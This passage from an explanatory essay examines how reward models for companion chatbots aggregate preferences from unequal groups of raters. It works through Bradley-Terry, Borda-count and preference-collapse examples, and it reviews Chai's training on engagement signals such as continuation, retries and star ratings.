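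*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared preferences across five countries. YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to their mother, and chose among four replies to each. Most sets of replies contrasted either traditional with secular values or security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar in all five. The team suspects the similarity arose because the requests were ordinary and unpolitical. Participants were also judging replies to requests they had not made, and might have cared about different things if the requests had been their own.

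The team, most of whom worked at Meta, then built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same countries. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices between identical options, which was almost impossible with PRISM. The paper's analysis focuses on countries and values, and it gives no figure for how much men and women differ.

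Its most useful finding for companion products is that when models wrote four replies to a request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained even one reply with traditional values. Asking a model for four replies that reflected diverse values raised this to 60%. Raters cannot show a preference for a kind of reply they aren't offered. If all of a companion's draft replies are affectionate, users who would like a cooler reply cannot choose one, and the ratings will make the groups look more alike than they are.

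### Why motive may predict more than gender

Gender is at best an indirect sign of what someone wants from a chatbot. In the Elon survey, 11% of male companion users and 6% of female ones had used AI for romantic chat. Suppose 80% of those who had done so prefer a flirtatious reply, as do 20% of the other users, and that gender makes no further difference. Then 27% of the men and 24% of the women would prefer it. The gap would be 60 percentage points between those who had used AI for romantic chat and those who hadn't, but only three between men and women.

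The 80% and 20% in this calculation are invented. None of the datasets records whether a rater came for romance, comfort or amusement, so nobody has tested the prediction. Gender might also matter among people with the same motive, for instance if male and female romance seekers like different kinds of flirtation. But the example shows how a study could find almost no difference between men and women on an app whose users disagreed sharply in their ratings.

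Some evidence suggests that men and women ask for different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), men were less likely than women to mention a category that combined helpfulness, friendship and love (regression coefficient −0.125, more than twice the size of the gap for politeness). The category is too broad to show whether friendship accounts for the difference. Stated wishes also need to be treated with caution, because what PRISM participants called important in the questionnaire was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply.

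### Whether a rating expresses a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many ratings do not express a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

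When the same person in PRISM rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One participant scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The first participant probably had no real preference about the greeting. The second may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

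In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent ones had been lowering the overall scores.

The participants were judging harmful requests, so a fifth of all preferences between replies would not necessarily flip too. Part of the effect may also arise because a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters could mean removing lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

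The objection still affects how to read group gaps, because random answers make groups look more alike. If a fifth of all choices were coin tosses, a group that really split 80 to 20 would appear to split 74 to 26, and the gap between romance seekers and casual chatters in the birthday example would shrink from 60 points to 48. Some of the disagreement within groups would also come from individuals answering inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so inconsistency is more likely to hide differences between groups than to create them.

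Groups could rate the same reply differently because they read the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Checking each rater's consistency would not reveal the problem, because each could apply their own meaning consistently. If one reading were more common among women, men and women would appear to disagree about the reply when they had answered different questions.

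The rater's mood or circumstances may also matter. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that paid raters under sustained stress come to reward different replies, and that these shifts would not average out if many raters worked under the same conditions. They offer no data and note that there is little public evidence about how supportive dialogue is ranked. If they are right, the same might be true of companion users. Someone who is lonely at midnight may reward reassurance that they would find excessive at midday, and an app used mostly at midnight would collect mostly ratings made in that lonely state.

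### Romantic and emotional replies

The evidence on emotional replies comes closest to companion use, but it leaves out the most important comparison, which is how much different groups want such replies from a chatbot. The emotional awareness ratings in the study by Ali and colleagues measure whether people recognised that quality, and someone can recognise it in a reply without wanting it from a chatbot.

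Kirk and colleagues tested companion-like behaviour more directly. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks. On average, participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. Moderate warmth did best. These averages would look the same whether all participants liked moderate warmth or some loved a great deal of it while others disliked it. The team could look for such a split in its existing data, since it asked participants beforehand whether they had used AI for companionship.

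Until someone tests this directly, it is reasonable to expect people with different motives to disagree about romantic replies, because a refusal to flirt defeats the purpose for a user who came for romance. PRISM's raters, who had mostly come to discuss other things, already rated refusals about nine points lower and replies with phrases such as "As an AI" about two points lower. But no study supports a figure like the 80% in the birthday example. There is even less reason to assume that a mostly male group of raters will make a companion more flirtatious, since the effect depends on why those men use it. A direct test would have men and women with different motives choose between the same romantic replies, then repeat some of the choices a week later.

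## What a single reward model learns from unequal groups

Nobody has measured how strongly people with different motives disagree about romantic replies, but we can work out how such a disagreement would affect training. The effect depends on how many ratings each group supplies and how strongly its members feel. A reward model that gives each reply a single score for all users closely reflects the number of ratings but loses much of the information about strength of feeling.

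### Two groups and one score

Suppose a companion app sometimes shows users two replies to the same message, one flirtatious and one neutral, and asks them to choose. Users in group A came for romance and prefer the flirtatious reply by 1 unit of score. Those in group B came for casual chat and prefer the neutral reply by 3 units. The app records which reply each user chose, but not the user's group.

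The Bradley-Terry formula turns each of these gaps into a probability. Write S(g) for 1 / (1 + e^−g), the chance that someone picks the flirtatious reply if they score it g units above the neutral one. Members of A pick it S(1) = 73.1% of the time, and members of B pick it S(−3) = 4.7% of the time. If A supplies a share w of the ratings, the flirtatious reply wins this share of all comparisons:

p = w × 0.731 + (1 − w) × 0.047

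With 80% of the ratings from A, p is 0.585 + 0.009, or 59.4%.

The reward model has to fit that figure with a single gap, g. Training looks for the g with the lowest average penalty, where the penalty is high if the model gave a low probability to a choice that users often made:

penalty = −[p × ln S(g) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − S(g))]

The slope of this curve is S(g) − p, so the penalty is lowest where S(g) equals p. In other words, the model's predicted win rate must match the observed one. Solving for g gives

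g = ln(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 59.4% gives a gap of 0.38 in favour of flirtation. *Differential Voting* (2026) restates the classical rule that, for a fixed pair of replies in a fixed context, the reply that wins most comparisons gets the higher score.

No user of this app has a gap of 0.38. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person whose tastes would fit such scores a "mythical user". One rating in five comes from someone who strongly dislikes flirtation, but the log would look the same if everyone were almost indifferent and leaned slightly towards it. To tell these situations apart, the company would need to know which choices came from the same person. If it asked everyone to choose twice, and each person's two choices were independent, 43% of the actual users would pick the flirtatious reply both times, compared with 35% if everyone were almost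 indifferent.

### Skewed sampling and lost intensity

The table repeats the calculation for three mixes of raters. Its last column averages the raters' own utility gaps between the two replies, so stronger preferences count for more. A negative value means the neutral reply has the higher average utility.

| Share of ratings from A | Flirtatious reply wins | Gap in the reward model | Gap in average utility |
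|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.9% | −0.45 | −1.0 |
| 70% | 52.6% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 59.4% | 0.38 | 0.2 |

Suppose half of the app's users belong to each group, but A supplies 80% of the ratings. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.38 instead of the correct −0.45. Nobody's preferences have changed, so the whole error comes from sampling, and a developer who knew each rater's group could remove it by reweighting. The skew could easily be worse. With the twelve-to-one mix of ratings in the first section's hypothetical app, the flirtatious reply would win 68% of comparisons.

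Now suppose that group A really does make up 70% of the users and supplies 70% of the ratings. The sample is representative, but the model still ranks the replies wrongly. Flirtation benefits 70% of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 30% by 3 units each, so the total loss (0.9) is larger than the total gain (0.7). Yet the flirtatious reply wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the model gives it the higher score.

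The error arises because the curve S flattens out. A preference of 1 unit moves a person's choices 23 percentage points away from an even split, but a preference three times as strong moves them only 45 points, less than twice as far. Group A therefore raises the win rate by about 16 points (70% of 23), and group B lowers it by about 14 (30% of 45). Stronger feelings in B would change little. Even if its members never chose the flirtatious reply, that reply would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use nearly the same example, with 70% of people mildly in favour of an option and 30% against it, and show that the standard method ranks that option higher however strongly the 30% object.

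They also derive a more general version. If a reply's utility to each user is a weighted sum of its features, and the differences between the paired replies follow a bell curve, the standard method recovers a weighted average of users' preferences. This average gives the most weight to people whose choices are hardest to predict and the least to people who nearly always choose the same way.

Average utility may not always be the better guide, because the calculation assumes that one person's unit of preference is worth the same as another's. The formula also infers how strongly people prefer a reply from how consistently they choose it. A member of B might pick the neutral reply 95% of the time because the choice is easy, without minding the other reply much.

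Ignoring how strongly users feel does not always favour flirtation. If romance seekers were a minority with strong preferences and everyone else slightly preferred neutral replies, the reward model would give the romance seekers too little weight. That might sometimes be for the best, since a product that gave full weight to its most extreme users could become dangerous.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

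The missing group label is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects people's feedback but is not among the reward model's inputs. A rater's mood and the instructions the rater received would also count.

Their example has both problems from the table. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which makes it slightly better for most customers and much worse for the few who need the money.

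With only two replies, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that most ratings favor. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more replies, the model ranks them by Borda count, which is named after a voting rule and measures a reply's average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a finite set of replies, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit.

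The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose the app also offers a curt reply, and that raters always pick the reply they like better. Sixty percent of raters rank the replies flirtatious, neutral, curt, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them neutral, curt, flirtatious. The flirtatious reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count, the average of its win rates, is 60%. The neutral reply beats the flirtatious one 40% of the time and the curt one every time, so its Borda count is 70%. The neutral reply therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the flirtatious one.

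Without the curt reply, the flirtatious one would have ranked above the neutral one. The drafts a chatbot offers can therefore change the order of two replies even if nobody's opinion of them changes. In a live app, the pairs are not a uniform sample. If the chatbot almost never writes a curt draft, nearly all the comparisons will be between the flirtatious and neutral replies, and the flirtatious reply will rank first, as the majority prefers.

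Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the 60% pretended to prefer the curt reply to the neutral one, the neutral reply's average would fall to 40% and the flirtatious reply would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. They trained reward models on these ratings, then used them to score pairs of replies to prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety rules. A model trained only on the harmlessness ratings scored the unsafe reply higher in 3.7% of cases. A model trained on both kinds of rating, without labels to distinguish them, did so in 25.1%. The hidden context here was the raters' task, but a reward model has the same difficulty when it is the raters' identity.

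The mixture was also detectable. The team trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the replies. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. A companion company could run the same test without knowing who its raters were, and the test would show that something was dividing them but not what it was.

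Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks replies by average utility if individuals' deviations from that average are independent across replies and have the same distribution for every reply, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape. The distribution is unlikely to be the same for every reply from a companion, because a flirtatious reply probably divides users much more than a greeting does.

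A weaker condition is enough for a pair of replies. Aouad and colleagues show that the reply with the higher average utility wins most comparisons if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes a reply more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The worked example meets this condition when the groups are equal, but not when 70% of raters come from A. With equal groups, the average gap is −1, half the raters are 2 units above it and half are 2 units below, and the model favours the reply with the higher average utility.

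### How much average welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve, divided by the average utility the trained one achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would mean nothing is lost.

Their model assumes that each user's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1. Users choose between replies according to a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own utilities, and a shared parameter β sets how closely choices follow those utilities. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at high values users almost always pick the reply they like better. The model also assumes an unlimited number of users, each drawn independently from the population the chatbot will serve, so the theorems describe what goes wrong even without skewed sampling.

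If each user makes only one comparison, no method of any kind can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

once there are enough possible replies. This is 1.08 at β = 1, 1.66 at β = 3 and 5.0 at β = 10. Group B's gap of 3 units requires a β of at least 3 on this scale. So in an app with preferences as strong as B's, there could be a population for which the best possible chatbot would give users 66% more utility, on average, than the one they got.

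In the proof's example population, a small minority values one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority values the special reply at 0 and all the others at the same tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every reply wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other reply. The log then looks like coin tosses, so no analysis of it can find the reply that matters so much to the minority.

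The worked example is milder. Suppose members of B value the neutral reply at 1 and the flirtatious one at 0, while members of A value the flirtatious one at 1/3 and the neutral one at 0. With 70% of users in A, the neutral reply has an average utility of 0.30 and the flirtatious one 0.233. Choosing the flirtatious reply gives a ratio of 1.29.

The usual procedure, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, does not reach the theoretical minimum distortion. Without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting version, the procedure's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. In the population that produces this exponential growth, most comparisons involve a reply that the chatbot is hardly allowed to use. The reward model fits those comparisons well but scores the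 remaining replies badly, and the chatbot must choose among them. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average, does achieve the minimum.

These are worst cases, and the only measurement so far on human ratings is less alarming. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They trained a single policy for everyone with Nash learning and checked it on six overlapping groups. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 1.28 times as much utility as the trained policy. In the main test, the simulated choices always followed the ratings, a setting in which the theoretical bound is infinite. The result may not carry over to companion products, because users may be more divided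 over flirtation than over coffee.

More information about each rater can shrink the loss. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds that a developer who must use one policy for everyone should aim for the average reward across types of user, which requires extra information about the raters. Pairwise choices do not reveal how large the groups are, because populations with different group sizes can produce the same win rate for every pair, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. According to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers would need rankings of three or more replies to identify the hidden types.

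Repeated questions are another source. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person compares the same two options several times on the same task, with independent choices and a known β. The number of repeats needed to rank options by average utility then grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect. Existing datasets rarely include repeats. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. A companion's heavy users give far more feedback, but they don't judge the same two replies repeatedly, and if they did, they would remember their earlier answers, so their choices wouldn't be independent.

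Data on how long people take to choose might also help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using it because psychologists have found that strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. This would be harder in a companion app than in a laboratory, because a user who takes a minute to choose may have put the phone down.

### From a small lead to nearly uniform replies

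A score gap of 0.38 sounds modest. The next stage of training can turn it into a chatbot that flirts almost every time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". In their example, 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% another, and the reward model reproduces that split perfectly. A chatbot trained only to maximise the reward model's score will still give the 51% reply every time, because any other reply would lower its average score. The proof assumes that the chatbot can represent any mix of replies and that training finds the exact optimum.

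The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens the effect. Let λ be its strength. At the optimum, the odds of a flirtatious reply over a neutral one are

odds after training = odds before training × e^(g / λ)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that λ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If it is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, the trained chatbot would choose flirtation 1% of the time when group A supplies half the ratings, 74% when it supplies 70%, and 98% when it supplies 80%. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if all raters chose consistently and split 80 to 20, the majority's reply would appear 99.9999% of the time.

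The starting model also matters. If it had written the flirtatious reply only 1% of the time, the same gap of 0.38 would raise that to about 32%. Xiao and colleagues treat the starting model's influence as a separate bias because it would remain even with a perfect reward model. When they drew pairs of replies from two small language models before this training, the models often gave one reply in a pair nearly all of the probability, possibly because the replies differed in length.

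Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. If half of the drafts are flirtatious and the reward model scores those above the neutral ones by any margin, picking the best of four drafts gives a flirtatious reply 94% of the time.

The formulas describe the end point of training, and developers often stop earlier. Still, there is some direct evidence of narrowing. Slocum and colleagues trained a language model on a public preference dataset and asked it for 100 short stories about a doctor and a relative. The model gave the doctor the same name in many of them. This shows a loss of variety, but not that any group of raters was disadvantaged.

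Near-uniform output can be reasonable. Suppose 80% of users want one reply, 20% want another, and both groups feel equally strongly. A chatbot that always gives the majority's reply pleases 80% of users. One that chose between the replies at random in the same proportions, without knowing which each user wanted, would please only 68% on average. When raters disagree by accident, as they may over two synonyms, ignoring the minority also removes some noise.

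When a model collapses to one group's reply, an error in the score can give every user the wrong reply. Kim and colleagues point out that if two groups are almost tied, a tiny change in their shares switches the output entirely from one group's reply to the other's, under both Nash learning and the usual method. In the worked example, the switch comes when A's share of the ratings passes 66%, but average utility favours flirtation only above 75%. Between those figures, a fully optimised chatbot would flirt with everyone and leave its users worse off on average.

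### When the chatbot can tell who is speaking

So far we have assumed that the reward model scores the two replies the same way for every user. A real reward model also takes the conversation as input, which can show what the user wants. Someone who has flirted with a companion for a month, for example, is clearly not in group B. If every conversation revealed the user's group, the reward model could learn a gap of 1 in A's conversations and −3 in B's, and the overall mix of raters would not affect either gap.

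A chatbot that adapts to its users could do better than any fixed policy. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of user who prefer different replies, each with a utility of 1 for the reply they prefer and 0 for the other. A chatbot that ignores the difference averages 0.5 at best, while one that adapts averages 1. In the coffee data, a policy that accounted for people's age, gender, coffee expertise and home circumstances cut the worst group's ratio from 1.28 to 1.08.

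They also prove when adapting works. If users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and almost all members of a known group share a favourite reply that training allows, their algorithm comes close to the best possible result for that group, given enough data. If the observable context gives no information about preferences, the algorithm cannot improve on the worst-case bound that Gölz and colleagues found.

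Most conversations fall in between. The earlier formula still holds, but w is now A's share of the ratings in conversations that look like this one. Suppose A supplies 80% of all ratings and a new user opens with "hi", which members of both groups do equally often. The greeting doesn't reveal the user's group, so w stays at 80% and the flirtatious reply gets the higher score.

Suppose instead that the newcomer mentions a dull meeting at work, and that members of B open this way twice as often as members of A. The odds that such a rating came from A fall from 4:1 to 2:1, but the flirtatious reply still wins 50.3% of comparisons. If members of B were three times as likely to open this way, it would win only 44%, and the neutral reply would win more often. Members of B therefore have to reveal a fair amount about themselves to get the reply they want, while members of A can get theirs without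 revealing anything.

The outcome also depends on whether the reward model can distinguish newcomers from regulars. Everyone who signs up has a first conversation, so ratings from first conversations may be less skewed than the rest. If the model's input shows that a user is new, it can learn from those ratings in particular. But if a newcomer's "hi" looks the same as a regular's, the regulars' ratings will largely determine how the companion greets newcomers.

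Knowing a newcomer's gender would add little if motive matters more, as in the previous section's example. The chatbot could learn more from a few past choices, but a newcomer hasn't made any, and there may be limits to what a model can infer from them. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a model that predicts a person's next choice from earlier ones without further training. They prove that for some people its predictions stay wrong even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times can solve the problem. The proof covers only a simplified one-layer network, so it doesn't show that a modern chatbot would fail.

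Skewed data also make it harder to learn what the smaller group wants, even when its members are easy to recognise. Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the main error term for a group shrinks with the square root of its number of raters. If one group has twelve times as many raters as the other, that term is about three and a half times as large for the smaller group. More data would eventually fix this if members of the smaller group stayed long enough to supply it.

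## Chai: rewarding replies that keep users talking

Chai, where people talk to characters written by other users, gave the clearest early public account of a companion app learning from implicit feedback. Its researchers described their method in 2023 and published the data behind it.

Chai had followed its users' behaviour from the start. Its founder, William Beauchamp, told the story in January 2025 on the Latent Space podcast episode *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. His first bots offered news and recipes, and nobody wanted them. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. Beauchamp concluded that people wanted conversation more than information, and built the company around that.

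### Three ways to label a reply

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to improve a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversation data made it bland. They then trained a much smaller language model as a reward model, and tried three ways of deciding from the app's logs whether a reply was good.

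The first label was whether the chat continued. In the simplest version, a reply was labeled good if the user sent another message, so only the last reply in each conversation was bad. The team later required two more messages, which made the last two replies bad. Under the second label, a reply was bad if the user pressed a button to request a new one, and good otherwise. The third was a star rating from one to four, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

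The dataset contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A conversation with 30 replies could appear 30 times, cut off one reply later each time. Each entry included the number of messages the user sent afterward, whether they asked for another reply, and any star rating they gave.

On the live app, GPT-J drafted four replies to each message, and Chai's reward model picked one (best-of-N sampling). Choosing from more drafts lengthened conversations further but cost more and took longer, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

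### What the trials found

Chai's main goal was retention, which the team measured as the share of new users who were active 30 days after their first conversation. In a controlled trial, they gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or with none. The table shows the changes relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model favoured | Average conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
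|---|---|---|
| The user continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined reward would raise that to about 130. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the combined reward may be no better than the no-retry reward alone, though both are probably better than rewarding continuation alone.

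The reward that lengthened conversations the most was also the least effective at bringing users back. Irvine and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps some replies get an answer without pleasing the user, as when a bored user answers a question out of politeness.

Star ratings were less useful by the team's measure. Users gave four stars in 84.3% of ratings and one star in 1.6%. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be chance. Models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9% to 10%. The team took this to mean that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. Some users may also tap four stars out of habit, in which case a four-star rating is weak evidence that the reply was good.

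The team reports no retention results for the star-based models, and conversation length isn't enough to infer them. The no-retry reward barely lengthened conversations either, but it still raised retention by a quarter.

The ratings also came from few people. Chai Research reported on its blog that users rated about 1% of replies, asked for a new version of about 20% and edited 3%. If the app was still requesting ratings for 5% of replies, users ignored about four in five requests.

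### Whose conversations fill the training data

Irvine and colleagues did not examine how much each user contributed to the training data. But each reply is a separate row in that data, which implies that heavy users contributed most of it.

Suppose 100 users have one conversation each, and the chatbot replies once to each message. If 20 users send 100 messages each and the other 80 send 5 each, the heavy users supply 2,000 rows and the light users 400, so a fifth of the users supply 83% of the rows.

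Real conversations on Chai were even more uneven. On 25 October 2022 the app had 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. So the longest 1.2% contained at least twice as many messages as the shortest half combined. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day at the time, so the longest conversations came from paying subscribers or people who returned day after day.

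A handful of these very long conversations could swing the average length, so the team left conversations of more than 100 messages out of that average. They describe no such limit on the training data. Chai Research writes that it "simply" sampled signals across dates and models to build a dataset of 170 million rows. Sampling rows at random would keep heavy users' share of the data the same.

Chai had a reason to keep every row. In its tests, ten times as many rows added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added only 5. Counting only five replies from each heavy user would shrink the data from the 100 users above from 2,400 rows to 500. If the same trend held, that would reduce the improvement by about 8 percentage points. The loss would have been temporary, since Chai's app was serving more than 70 million replies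 a day and could have collected more rows from other users.

### Learning who is talking instead of what to say

Heavy users also produce different labels. Every conversation ends once, however long it is. If only the last reply counts as bad, a chat with 5 replies yields 20% bad labels and a chat with 50 yields 2%, compared with 40% and 4% if the last two count as bad.

A reward model could therefore learn which topics heavy users like instead of which replies are good. Suppose that, among the same 100 users, 30% of the replies to heavy users are flirtatious, compared with 10% of those to light users, and that flirtation has no effect on when anyone leaves.

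| | Heavy users | Light users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious replies | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Chats ending after one | 6 | 8 | 14 (2.2%) |
| Other replies | 1,400 | 360 | 1,760 |
| Chats ending after one | 14 | 72 | 86 (4.9%) |

In the combined data, chats end less than half as often after a flirtatious reply as after any other. A reward model that doesn't distinguish heavy users from light ones would score flirtation higher, even though flirtation made no user more likely to keep talking. Giving each user equal weight would only narrow the gap, with chats ending after about 12% of flirtatious replies and 17% of others, because heavy users would still receive more flirtation and be less likely to leave after any given reply.

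This mistake affects users only if it changes which of the four drafts scores highest. During a romantic conversation, the reward model may raise all four scores by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged. But if a newcomer has only said "hi", the drafts may differ in topic, and the one that resembles heavy users' conversations would score highest.

In most of the later tests, the reward model also read only the last 256 tokens of a conversation, or roughly 200 words, so it often could not have distinguished a user who had sent ten messages from one who had sent a thousand.

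In the trials, people who received the chosen replies did return more often, so Chai's reward models did more than pick up coincidences of this kind. But the trials don't show which people returned. Suppose half of an app's new users want romance and half want casual chat, and that 15% of the romance users and 5% of the casual users would normally still be active after a month. If a reward model raised retention to 22% among romance users and lowered it to 4% among casual users, overall retention would rise from 10% to 13%, a 30% improvement, even though the app would serve casual users slightly worse.

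Irvine and colleagues do not break down their results by gender, age or motive, so readers cannot check whether this happened. They cite "changing user demographics" as a reason not to compare trials from different times, and they compared each reward model only with a chatbot running over the same period. This makes the comparisons fair, but it does not balance the reward models' training data.

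### Chai's training since 2023

Chai kept its reward model and changed the chatbots that used it. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-day trial in which the app picked one of three small chatbots at random to write each reply. Each chatbot used the reward model to choose among its drafts. The mixture retained users better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 did.

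Lu and colleagues concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". They also measure the average time users spend on the app, which gives heavy users more influence than retention does. Retention counts each person once on a given day, however many messages they send, but someone who stays for three hours adds as much to total time as eighteen people who stay for ten minutes each.

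By January 2025 Chai had about 1.4 million daily users, and the app was drafting 16 replies to each message instead of four. Beauchamp told Latent Space that a reward model can start by simply predicting whether the user will respond. Chai was also collecting explicit feedback by showing users replies from two models and asking which was better. It used about 5,000 of these judgments to rank each new model.

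One of the hosts asked why Chai used a single ranking of models for all users when some came for role-play, some for therapy and some for sex. Beauchamp answered that people's preferences are "pretty correlated". One person might give a joke ten out of ten and another seven, he said, but one rarely loves what the other finds boring.

If Beauchamp is right, the skew in Chai's data does little harm. He runs a company that tests dozens of models a day, so he is better placed than most people to know. But he gave no figures, and he also said that AI characters are still much less varied than YouTube videos, and that the videos YouTube recommends to him look nothing like the ones it recommends to his sister. So users may agree about Chai's replies partly because the replies are so alike.

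Chai's more recent statements suggest that it no longer trains for engagement alone. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned four companion companies about their practices from July to September 2025. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai said it fine-tuned its models on the chat histories of individual users and of users collectively. Chai also said it removed harmful material before training and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies. eSafety did not test these claims.

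Some of those histories may have come from children. Chai took no action against users below its minimum age, and in the regulator's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 1% had used the app. This is one of the few public figures on who uses Chai.

Chai Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* also says that the company trains on "curated user feedbacks". Curation could include limiting how much any one user contributes, but the FAQ does not mention such a limit. More recently, Chai Research's *AI Post Training* announced a tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. Any bias in the reward can now alter the chatbot itself, not just the choice among its drafts. Engagement remains a stated aim. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a company press release from July, describes the app as "designed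 to be the most engaging social AI" and reports revenue of more than $100 million a year.

### The case for engagement

Companion companies have good reasons to learn from users' behaviour. It costs almost nothing to collect, while paid annotators are expensive and may judge someone else's role-play poorly. Chai Research argues that it is harder to tell whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate.

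Behaviour is also hard to fake. A careless rater can score a reply in a second, but a long chat can take up an hour of the user's time. Beauchamp says of consumers that "You can't trick them", because anyone who gets bored with Chai can easily switch to another app such as Character.AI.

This argument is stronger for retention than for conversation length. A reply that keeps someone talking tonight but leaves them feeling foolish tomorrow would make them less likely to return. Chai's trial supports this distinction, because the reward that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at retaining users.

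Even so, people can return to something they would not choose on reflection. Beauchamp told Latent Space that he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, and wondered whether such improvements were superficial.

Some good replies also end a conversation. If the user whose sister forgot her birthday feels better after the chatbot's reply and goes to bed, that reply gets the same label as one that made her close the app in disgust. Checking whether she came back the next day might distinguish the two, but Chai used retention to compare reward models, not to label the replies that trained them.

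## Meta: training characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger

Meta relied less on its users' reactions than Chai did. The conversations came from people chatting with its AI characters, but paid annotators made most of the judgements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 versions of a model this way between January 2024 and April 2025. It also reports what went wrong, including several cases in which the kind of conversation people were having distorted the training data.

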